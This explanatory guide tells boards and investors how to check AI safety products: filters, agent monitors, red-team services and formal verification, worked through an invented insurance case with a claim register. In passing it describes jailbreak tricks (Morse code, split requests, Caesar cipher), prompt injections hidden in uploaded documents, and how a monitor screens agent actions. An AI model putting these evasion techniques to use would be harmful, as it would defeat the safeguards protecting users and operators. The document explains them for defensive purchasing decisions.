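# Due diligence on AI safety products: what executives and boards should check before buying or investing

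## What AI safety products are and why their claims are hard to check

AI safety products are tools and services that companies sell to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some block dangerous messages or actions as they happen, and others search a system for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Demand for these products has grown as AI has spread. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memo to company boards from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that 88% of businesses use AI in at least one function. It also warns that a business stays accountable for what an AI tool produces even when another company built the tool. Buying a safety product does not change that, so a board has good reason to find out what the product can do before paying for it.

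Most of these products protect a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. Models usually learn to do this from data. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get past these safeguards with specially worded messages called jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of writing a request in Morse code and splitting it into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations.

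In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the model will process for somebody else. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a question list for investors from the University of Tennessee, gives the example of a document that a user asks the AI to summarise. The user may be honest, and a product that checks only what users type would miss the attack.

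### The kinds of product

| Kind | Takes in | Does | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Messages to a model, or the model's replies | Scores each one for signs of harm | A pass, a block or a flag |
| Monitor | The actions of a running AI system | Looks for dangerous behaviour | An approval, a block or an alert to a person |
| Testing or red-team service | Access to the customer's AI system | Attacks it or runs set tests on it | A list of weaknesses |
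| Tool that reads internal activity | The numbers inside a model as it computes | Links patterns in them to concepts or behaviour | An explanation or a warning |
| Verification software | A program or model, and an exactly worded property | Searches for a mathematical proof that the property holds | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |
| Research programme | Money | Works on an unsolved problem | Papers and prototypes, perhaps a product later |

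Filters, also called "guardrails", are the easiest AI safety products to picture. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) gave a small language model 720 harmful prompts. The model answered 527 of them (73.2%) without a filter and 17 (2.4%) with a filter on the input. The 2.4% measures the filter and the model together, so the filter alone may have missed more. The model refused more than a quarter of the prompts without a filter, and it may also have refused some that the filter let through.

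Filters can also reject legitimate questions, so a buyer needs both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases the product catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Neither figure is much use alone, because software that blocked every message would have a perfect detection rate but would also block every legitimate question.

Monitors matter most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or sending payments. The safety company Apollo Research sells a monitor for agents that write software. Its *Announcing Watcher Live* describes checking each action in up to three stages. Fixed rules approve or deny about 55% of actions. A fast, cheap model checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger, more expensive model, which makes the final decision. Apollo reports that the product catches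 93% of high-severity failures, with false alarms on under 1% of harmless actions. Investors have also funded a similar product from the start-up Bay, whose software vets what an agent is about to do and can stop it or refer the decision to a person. Dina's *Bay raises $50m for AI agent security after nine months in stealth* (2026) reports that the company raised $50 million.

A testing service reports problems in an AI system, but someone still has to fix them. The service may score the system on a benchmark, which is a fixed and usually public set of test cases. It may also use a red team, which is a group of people, or software, that attacks the system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses. Promptfoo sells tools of this kind to large businesses, which use them to find and fix security problems in AI systems during development.

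Tools that read a model's internal activity come from a field called interpretability. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents one such tool, Silico, as a way to see what drives a model's predictions and to debug the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, such methods were not yet widely used, nor known to work as well as other ways of evaluating models. The report also notes that mathematical verification relies on proofs that assume test conditions match the conditions of use, and that these proofs could not yet be scaled to large models. If a vendor describes a product as "verified", the buyer should therefore ask whether the proof covers the model itself or the ordinary software around it.

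Goodfire's main asset is research, and much of what its investors paid for does not exist yet. The company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion to advance the science of how AI models work inside, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

### An invented case: the insurance company

Suppose an insurance company runs a customer-service assistant that handles 1 million messages a day. A seller offers the company a filter for $600,000 a year and claims that it catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A malicious message might be a jailbreak meant to extract another customer's policy details, or a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. This example and its figures are invented.

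*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark study, compared 18 real filters, and its results give some idea of how ambitious the seller's offer to the insurer is. One of the better balanced filters, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Its detection rate is about what the seller claims, but its false-alarm rate is nine times the seller's 1%. Several well-known filters blocked harmless content much more often. The seller's claim could still be true, since the insurer's customers write different messages from the ones in a benchmark and a filter built for one task may do better at it. But because the 1% is so far below PolyGuard-8B's rate, it is the figure to ask about first.

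### Three ways to commit money

If the insurer only bought a licence, it would risk the fee and, more seriously, whatever it relied on the filter to protect. It would also depend on the seller staying in business and continuing to maintain the product. For example, development of LLM Guard, a free filter from Protect AI, slowed after Palo Alto Networks bought the company. The last release was in May 2025, according to Cankurt in *LLM Guard*, and the project was archived in July 2026, according to Grepture, which sells a competing product. Archived software still runs, but it doesn't receive updates to deal with new attacks.

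Users of Guardrails AI, whose filter framework has more than 250,000 downloads a month, may face something similar. The legal AI company Harvey (2026) announced in September that it had bought the firm and that the team would immediately start working on Harvey's own projects. The announcement contains no promise to existing users.

An investor with a minority stake owns too little of a company to control it, so it risks its capital while others decide what to build and when to sell. Citi Ventures, the bank's investment arm, announced a stake in the filter company Lakera in August 2024. The following year, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for a reported $300 million, though SecurityWeek notes that the price was never officially disclosed. In *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, Purushotham, the head of Citi Ventures, lists Lakera's own training data and its founder's vision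 of a future full of AI agents among the company's attractions. Testing the filter would not settle whether that vision is right, so an investor needs evidence about the company's prospects as well as its product.

An acquirer takes on the whole company, including its contracts and any promises it cannot keep. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists $650 million for Protect AI, an estimated $500 million for Robust Intelligence and $180 million for CalypsoAI. Even the smallest of these is 300 times the insurer's annual licence fee. Much of the price is for the staff, who can leave, and UT Ventures warns that losing two key engineers can collapse a small team's capability.

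An acquisition can also change a product's value to its other users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo. A business that uses Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models would then be relying on a tool owned by the maker of those models.

### Why the evidence is hard to judge

Serious harms are rare, so ordinary use produces little evidence. Apollo's monitor blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic. If the insurer's filter ran for a month without a known incident, it might have stopped every attack, there might have been no attacks, or some might have succeeded without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remained limited for most risks. Sellers therefore create harmful cases to test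 their products. Apollo inserted failures into records of real coding sessions, which gave it a test set of 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. This is a sensible method, but the detection rate it produces is for artificial failures, and real ones may look different.

A filter's test score also goes out of date much faster than a fire door's, because attackers adapt. Developers patch the weaknesses they know about and attackers look for new ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a game of "cat and mouse". Old tricks can keep working too. The filters in *TRACE* remained vulnerable to requests disguised with simple codes, such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. Early in 2026, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate of prompt injection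 at about 50% when attackers had ten attempts. Developers had been bringing that rate down, so the exact number will have dated, but the insurer could still learn little from a seller's single-attempt figure about how a filter would perform against repeated attempts.

Claims about a safety product can also become outdated because developers replace their AI models every few months. A model update, whether a small adjustment or a complete replacement, can affect a safety product in two places, because the product guards one model and often runs on another. Apollo's monitor, in its default setting, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the quick check and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final decision. Apollo measured the 93% with that pair, so a different pair would need a new measurement. UT Ventures tells investors to ask what happens to a product if its model provider triples the price, withdraws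 the version in use or cuts off access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that an audit conclusion about a leading AI company may mislead in some respects within days or weeks, even if it was accurate when the auditors reached it. Cleary Gottlieb tells boards that one-time due diligence is insufficient.

Finally, the seller usually runs the tests. Apollo built the test cases for its monitor and adjusted the monitor's settings to get the best results on its own evaluations. It also chose which cases the two headline rates would cover. On its ten-point severity scale, the detection rate covers cases rated 8 to 10 and the false alarm rate covers cases rated 1 to 3. Neither rate covers an action rated 7, such as overwriting the main copy of code that colleagues share. Buyers can weigh these choices only because Apollo publishes them.

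Adjusting a product on the same cases later used to test it tends to inflate its score. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saw a mild form of this with their own filter. A two-stage version did slightly better than a simpler one on the data they used to compare the two, but the advantage did not hold up consistently on cases they had set aside.

Outside assessments are only a partial check on a vendor's claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information. They were writing about the makers of the most advanced models, but a company selling a filter has the same reasons to want a good result. Some testers also sell safety products. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists a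 July 2026 campaign of attacks on Anthropic's monitor for its coding agents, and Apollo sells a monitor for the same agents. Its findings may still be right, but readers should know about this commercial interest. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reads recent enforcement by US regulators as showing that it is not enough for a buyer to rely on a vendor's statements without independent validation.

The insurance company works in a fixed order. It first lists every claim the seller makes and sorts each as proven, demonstrated or planned. It then checks the proofs, reads the test results, compares the test conditions with its own customer service and assesses the plans. Next, it asks who verified the results and what any certificate or insurance policy covers. Finally, it tries the filter on its own messages before negotiating terms and taking the decision to the board.

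## Sorting the seller's claims: proven, demonstrated or planned

Sales material for a safety product often mixes what the product does today, what it once did in a test and what the company hopes to add. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, contains three questions that help a buyer separate them: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim?

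Their main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Even experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. When an AI model scores well, some developers claim it has reached graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score mostly supports the narrower claim that the model can answer multiple-choice questions at that level in biology, physics and chemistry. The score is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering. It is hardly any evidence of a general ability to reason.

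The guide also distinguishes things that people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. Likewise, the insurance company can count the malicious messages a filter blocks, but it cannot count "protection" or "peace of mind". If a seller promises protection, the insurer has to ask which countable result the seller means.

### Building a claim register

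A claim register is a table, which can be a spreadsheet, where the buyer lists every claim the seller makes, its status, the evidence for it and what would show it to be false. The buyer fills it in from the seller's website, slides, technical documents and emails, and from meeting notes, since a salesperson may promise more in conversation than in writing.

Each row holds one claim in the seller's own words. The exact words matter because "can block" and "blocks" are different promises. Many sentences contain more than one claim. The seller's promise about detection and false alarms, for example, takes two rows because the filter could meet one figure and miss the other.

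The register needs a column for the conditions under which each claim holds, such as the product version, settings, language and kind of messages. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point of current practice. The buyer should therefore expect gaps in this column and ask the seller to fill them.

The column for what would show the claim false is probably the most useful one for a reader without technical training, because it gives a colleague something specific to look for. If neither the buyer nor the seller can name a result that would count against a claim, the claim is too vague to pay for.

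### Three kinds of claim

A **proven claim** follows from stated assumptions by an argument that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. A buyer can test this by asking the seller for the exact statement, the full list of assumptions and the argument. If the seller cannot produce all three, the claim is not proven, though the product may still be good. Even a proven claim may cover much less than the word "proven" suggests.

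A **demonstrated claim** rests on results observed in a described test or in use. The buyer asks what happened, when, with which version of the product, and how the testers counted the results. The description should be detailed enough for another team to repeat the test, or at least to see where its own conditions differ.

A **planned claim** describes what the product will do and has no results to support it yet. The buyer asks to see the feature working today in the version the contract would cover. If the seller's answer includes a future date, the claim is planned.

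Some claims about the current product come with no evidence. The insurer marks these "open" and asks the seller for support. It should not mark them "planned", because the feature may already exist and work well, and the seller may just not have sent the test report. If a claim is still open when the contract arrives, the insurer should treat it as unsupported.

Every row also needs a date, because a claim's status can change. A planned claim becomes a demonstrated one when somebody tests the finished feature. A demonstrated claim may need a new test when the seller replaces the model inside the product.

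### Grading demonstrated claims

The register should also grade demonstrated claims, because they vary widely in strength. The lowest grade goes to a staged demo, in which the seller picks the messages and may have rehearsed with them. Such a demo shows that the product can do something at least once, but not how often.

The next grade is the seller's own test. It covers many cases and produces a rate, but the seller chooses the cases and settings. Apollo Research's 93% figure for its monitor belongs in this grade, although Apollo described its test in unusual detail.

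In an outside test, such as *TRACE*'s comparison of 18 filters, someone other than the seller makes those choices. That usually makes it stronger evidence than the seller's own test, but the test cases may still be very different from an insurance customer's messages.

The strongest grade of evidence is a record of use with real customers and real traffic, provided somebody counted the failures. The low rate at which Apollo's monitor blocks actions in daily work shows how seldom it interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through. Because the same record can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another, the buyer should grade each claim separately, not the product as a whole.

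### How this compares with technology readiness levels

Some sellers, especially those with a background in defence or aerospace, may describe a product's maturity with an older scale called technology readiness levels. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The scale now has nine levels. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means that researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and at level 2 any practical use is still speculative. At level 4, a team has tested a basic version in the laboratory. At level 7, a prototype has worked in its real operating environment, and at level 9, the finished system has succeeded in a mission.

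Levels 1 and 2 correspond roughly to the register's planned claims, levels 3 to 8 to increasingly realistic tests, and level 9 to a track record in actual use.

GAO has some evidence that the levels matter. The US Army's Comanche helicopter programme began with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs later grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. A Jaguar car whose new cruise control and voice controls started at level 8 had no cost growth or delay. GAO notes that the Comanche had other problems, and its comparison lists only four products, so the figures illustrate the danger of immature technology but don't measure it.

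A buyer can borrow two of the scale's rules. The first is that the least mature part sets the level for the whole. If a filter combines well-tested software for typed messages with a new scanner for documents, an insurer that needs both should judge the product by the scanner. The second is that ratings expire. Experts told GAO that a rating is good for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. GAO also warns that contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before they win the contract.

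The scale is a poor fit for AI safety products, mainly because it measures maturity and not performance. A filter could run at a hundred companies for years, reach level 9 and still miss half of all attacks. GAO says that a readiness assessment does not establish whether a system can meet its performance goals. It also found in 2020 that methods for rating software-only products were still developing, partly because software has no physical properties to observe.

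In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. They call NASA's full process "overkill" for this purpose and propose a lighter one with ten levels, from 0 to 9. Because a system's performance can decline unnoticed after release, level 9 requires continuous monitoring. Any change to a component of the released version sends the product back to level 7 or earlier. Under this rule, a filter whose maker changed the underlying model every few months would lose its top rating each time.

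Even this version does not deal fully with attackers who adapt. Lavin and colleagues call for tests with deliberately misleading inputs at level 6, but a product that passes them may still fail against tricks invented later. The scale also has no natural place for a mathematical proof about finished software. If the seller quotes a readiness level, the insurer can record it as evidence of maturity but still has to sort and grade each claim.

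Lavin and colleagues also propose a short "card" that records a technology's results next to its limits. Their example card, for a tool that examines images of brain tissue, reports an accuracy above 0.97 on five main brain cancers. It also states that the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and that nobody has yet validated the tool for other diseases. If the filter's seller has a document like this, the buyer can use it to fill in much of the conditions column.

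### The insurer's register

Suppose the seller's brochure contains this paragraph, which is invented like the rest of the case:

> Our proven filter already protects 40 financial firms. It catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary ones. Formally verified routing means no message reaches your assistant unchecked. The filter stops hidden instructions in uploaded documents, learns from every new attack and keeps your customers safe.

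The paragraph contains seven claims. After a call with the seller, the insurer's register looks like this:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Conditions | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proven filter already protects 40 financial firms" | Demonstrated: record in use, but only of sales | A customer list | Unknown how many firms let the filter block messages | Firms on the list that only ran a trial or have switched it off |
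| "Catches 90% of malicious messages" | Demonstrated: seller's own test | A one-page summary that does not define "malicious" | English only; previous version of the filter | A fresh set of malicious messages of which it catches clearly fewer than 90% |
| "Wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary ones" | Demonstrated: seller's own test | The same summary | Messages from a bank's customers | Clearly more than 1% of the insurer's own ordinary messages flagged |
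| "No message reaches your assistant unchecked" | Proven | A proof and its assumptions, which an outside engineer can check | Every message must enter through the seller's software | A message in the assistant's records with no matching filter result |
| "Stops hidden instructions in uploaded documents" | Demonstrated: staged demo | One doctored repair invoice on a video call | Typed documents; no scans or photographs | One hidden instruction that gets through |
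| "Learns from every new attack" | Planned | An engineer's remark that the feature will arrive next spring | Customers must agree to share their messages | Spring passes without the feature, or a reported attack keeps working |
| "Keeps your customers safe" | Open | None | None stated | Nothing, as worded |

Most of the useful entries came from the call, not the brochure. The seller's staff knew that the test had used a bank's messages and an older version of the filter, but the brochure left this out. The seller has therefore not yet shown the 90% or the 1% for the product on offer or for customers like the insurer's, though both figures could still be true.

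The last column also shows how much each claim promises. "Stops hidden instructions" has no exceptions, so a single failure would disprove it. The seller would probably object that no filter is perfect, and the insurer could then ask how often the filter fails. "Keeps your customers safe" is too vague to disprove, so the insurer should give it no weight unless the seller replaces it with a claim that can be tested.

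### How labels slide

In the brochure's first sentence, "proven" means that the product has customers, as it often does in ordinary speech. But a customer list is only evidence that the seller can sell the filter. To learn whether it works, the insurer would have to ask some of the 40 firms how long they have used it, whether they let it block messages and whether anyone has counted the attacks it missed.

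The claim "learns from every new attack" describes a planned feature as if it already existed. The brochure's writer may have expected the feature to be ready by the time anyone read about it. Asking to see it work today will immediately show that it isn't ready, whereas asking whether the product has it may only get a yes.

Undefined rates are harder to spot because a number looks precise. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose AI software drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff, announced in a press release that it had produced more than 1 million summaries. The points at the top gave a rate of "<.001" for hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that an AI system presents as fact. The main text gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The two figures match if .001 is a fraction, meaning 1 in 1,000, but a reader who took it for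 a percentage would understand 1 in 100,000. The company did not define "severe" in the release.

The company's chief executive added that it was "on track" for fewer than 1 severe error in 1 million summaries. The wording makes clear that this is a planned claim, but a buyer should still keep it in a separate row from the rate the company said it had already achieved.

Pieces later advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These two rates are equal, despite the different labels. The limit for severe errors was now a hundred times lower than in the press release, down from 1,000 per million summaries to 10. The software may have improved that much, or the company may have changed what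 it counted as severe. A hospital could not have told which from the figures alone.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, after alleging that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The company paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that the rates were false. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces said that it had reported its rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity, and that the industry had no common system for doing this. That may well be true, and without a common standard a buyer needs to see the seller's definition to know what counts as a "severe" error.

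The settlement's terms address this gap. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), for five years Pieces must either disclose what any measurement in its marketing means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known limitations and likely misuses. The law firm Kelley Drye suggests in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that businesses can turn such terms into questions for their own AI suppliers. The insurer could start by asking what "malicious" means in the 90% claim and how the seller calculated the figure.

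Even a well-defined rate may not be comparable with another seller's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful behaviour the attacker wants. The figure depends on what counts as success, who or what judges it, which attacks the testers use and how they count repeated tries. They argue that comparing rates measured in these different ways is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

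They also point out that a definition can be precise and still useless. For example, testers could count a reply as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The insurer therefore has to check that the seller's definition of "malicious" includes the attacks the company fears, such as instructions hidden in repair invoices.

### Why the labels are not a ranking

A demonstrated claim can be more useful than a proven one, so the order "proven, demonstrated, planned" is not a ranking from best evidence to worst. In the insurer's register, the only proven claim is that every message passes through the filter before it reaches the assistant. Even if the proof is flawless, a filter that approved every message would satisfy it just as well. The seller's own test of the detection rate is much less rigorous, but it is more useful to the insurer because it bears directly on how many attacks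 get through.

The proof is still useful because even a large test could miss an unusual route by which messages skip the filter, and an attacker who found that route could use it repeatedly. If the proof's assumptions hold, it rules out every such route. The proof and the test support different claims, and the insurer needs both to be true.

Planned claims can matter most to an investor. Goodfire's backers were mainly buying unfinished research, and a ranking that put plans last would have led them to ignore it.

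The labels do not rank the claims, but they are useful because each kind of claim fails in a different way and needs a different check. A proof may rest on an assumption that does not hold in the buyer's system, so an engineer who knows that system should read the assumptions. A test result may not carry over to new messages or new attacks, so someone needs to compare the test with the buyer's own traffic. A plan may run late or never work, so the buyer has to look at the seller's staff, money and past delivery.

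The insurer can decide which rows to check first by asking what it would lose if each claim were false. If the filter's ability to learn from new attacks arrived a year late, the insurer would be no worse protected than on the day it signed. But if the filter missed instructions hidden in documents, the assistant might approve fraudulent repair bills. The only evidence that the filter catches such instructions is one invoice that the seller chose, so the insurer should ask for better evidence on that claim before it spends much time on the proof.

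## Checking claims of mathematical proof

The insurer's register contains one proven claim, that no message reaches the assistant unchecked. Nobody at the company has to follow the mathematics to assess it, because software can check each step of the proof. The insurer does have to work out what the proof is about, and most of that work takes careful reading more than mathematics.

### How formal verification works

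Engineers call this kind of proof formal verification. They start by writing the property they want as a specification, in a language with exact rules, much like a programming language. "No message reaches your assistant unchecked" might become "for every message the assistant receives, the filter has already returned a result". That specification would still be true if the filter flagged a message as malicious and the software delivered it anyway, a gap that is easy to miss in the brochure's wording.

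The engineers also need a model of the program, meaning a mathematical description of what each instruction does. They then write a proof, a chain of small logical steps from the model to the specification, and run it through a proof checker, software that rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Unlike a test, the proof covers every message the model allows.

Even an AI model that often makes mistakes can write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that invented nonsense does no harm, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again. Checkers can also have bugs, so careful teams use more than one. Slides from the makers of Lean (2026), a popular proof checker, note that disagreements between independently written checkers reveal bugs that a single one would miss. Still, a proven claim is unlikely to fail because of a checker bug. Most failures come from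 what the engineers chose to prove and what they assumed.

### Four questions to ask of any proof

A buyer should ask what property the proof establishes, which object it applies to, what assumptions it relies on and up to what bound it holds. Each question matters in a project from October 2026, in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (free code that other programs build on). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the proofs.

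The property is that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Ruling out these errors is valuable because attackers can sometimes use them to take over a computer. But the property doesn't cover whether the program's results are correct, so a library that misread every date could still have it.

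EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into a library by a particular route. Developers already used these programs to throw random inputs at the libraries and wait for a crash. The project turned each test into a statement that no possible input causes a crash. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that no test program reaches.

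The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, one family of computer chips. Many business servers use x86 chips, which run different machine code from the code in the proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux, so this gap may narrow. In some cases, Claude had to repair bugs before it could finish a proof. A company still running the unrepaired version gets no guarantee from that proof.

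The assumptions include a simplified description of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. The proofs do not cover problems that arise when a program runs several tasks at once or loads other code while running, or when the hardware is faulty, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

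The bound is 64 MB of input. A letter or an invoice would fit easily, but a customer's video of a damaged car could exceed it.

If a seller's product ran the proven version of one of these libraries under conditions similar to those in the proof, the buyer would have good evidence against one serious kind of bug. The work also found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, according to OpenNET. But the proofs do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs, or that a product built on them is secure. They also don't cover how AI models behave, including Claude, which wrote the proofs.

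Other teams have proved richer properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and software checked them. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. A buyer should ask any seller how many such lines their proof depends on, because an expert has to read them.

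### What seL4 cost and how it has held up

Until recently, few companies could afford proofs like these. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Klein (2009) reported that the proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on tools and methods and 11 on the proof itself. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

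The Anthropic project took a few weeks. It is not directly comparable to the seL4 project, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes, a much stronger property than not crashing. Proofs clearly take much less effort than they used to, but this comparison is not enough to determine exactly how much less.

seL4 also has a long record in use. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case where the verified code departed from its specification. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it, including the code that starts the kernel and the parts that rely on assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own account, but the project publishes its assumptions, so outsiders know where to look for faults. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 1,200 lines of start-up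 code that the proof leaves out. It also warns that the proof of confidentiality does not cover secrets that leak through timing, when an attacker learns something from how long the computer takes to respond.

Updating the software can also require more work on the proof. When the seL4 team added one small feature, correcting the proof took one person less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it invalidated facts that the rest of the proof relied on. AI will have reduced this work too, but a buyer should still ask whether the seller repeats the proof for every release.

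### Why more products will be "proven"

Falling costs will bring more proofs to market, and AI is also creating demand for them. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that when AI agents write programs, people understand the code less well and need another way to be sure it is correct. Investors have noticed this demand, and Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the company, founded early in 2026, raised that sum in its first large funding round. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a pitch from the established verification firm Galois, suggests that customers may no longer have to race to patch the next weakness.

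Some of these products will be very good, but Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technology, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Making proofs easier to produce also does not guarantee good specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example from school algebra in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to x multiplies the result by 9. When the tool translated the claim for a proof checker, it added a condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

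A proof that a filter stops every malicious message would be just as empty if it assumed that all incoming messages were harmless. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements passed the software's checks of form, but only 60.5% kept the intended meaning. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress how much expertise it needs, but the algebra example is easy to confirm by hand.

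### Two other guarantees that sellers may call proof

**Certified robustness** is a guarantee that an AI system's answer will not change if an attacker alters the input by less than a stated amount. The amount might be a total change in pixel brightness for images, or a number of added words for text.

Suppose a filter checks each message as it arrives, then again with the last word removed, then with the last two removed, and so on, up to 20 words. It blocks the message if any version looks malicious. An attacker cannot take a request that the filter would block and get it through by adding up to 20 words of gibberish to the end. The proof is that one of the shortened versions would be the original request.

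The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21 words, puts the gibberish at the beginning or rephrases the request. It also doesn't help with malicious requests that the filter would have missed without the gibberish. Because each message now gets 21 checks, false alarms are more likely. A buyer offered certified robustness should ask what kind and size of change the guarantee covers, and for what share of realistic malicious messages it holds.

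**Cryptographic attestation** is evidence of which software a computer has loaded. A chip in the machine calculates a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The customer's own computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint. As long as the key stays secret and the chip works properly, the customer knows what code was running.

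Attestation can show which code a seller is running, but not whether that code is safe. A filter that misses half of all attacks can have a valid attestation. Attestation is most useful alongside other evidence, such as a proof or test of one version of a filter, because it can show that the seller is still running that version.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Some researchers hope to go much further and prove limits on the harm that a whole AI system can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for an approach that needs a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable and a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

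The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares this with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

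Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear most happen to bodies and societies, which nobody can describe exactly enough to prove anything about them. For the insurer's assistant, engineers could write an exact rule that it never pays out more than $500 without a person's approval, and they might prove that the payment software enforces the rule. But nobody knows how to write an equally exact rule that the assistant never misleads a grieving customer about a policy.

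Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define formally. They suggest defining it for one setting at a time, using several specifications together, and building world models that err on the side of caution. They would also accept a limit on the probability of harm where a full proof isn't achievable. These replies are reasonable for a factory machine, where engineers can describe most of what might happen, but weaker for a system that talks to the public. The bridge comparison has the same weakness, because engineers have good equations for how steel behaves under load but not for how people react to messages.

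The proofs from 2026 answer a different doubt, about whether anyone could afford to verify widely used software, but they do not make harm easier to define. In one part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote a new program for running a subset of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this version and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known oddities, according to OpenNET. The team could make this comparison because Python has a standard version, but there is no equivalent standard of harmlessness for testing an AI system.

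A buyer who hears that an AI system is "provably safe" should ask exactly which rule it has been proven to follow. The claim may be proven if the seller can name a rule, such as a payment limit, but if the seller describes a research programme instead, the proof is still planned.

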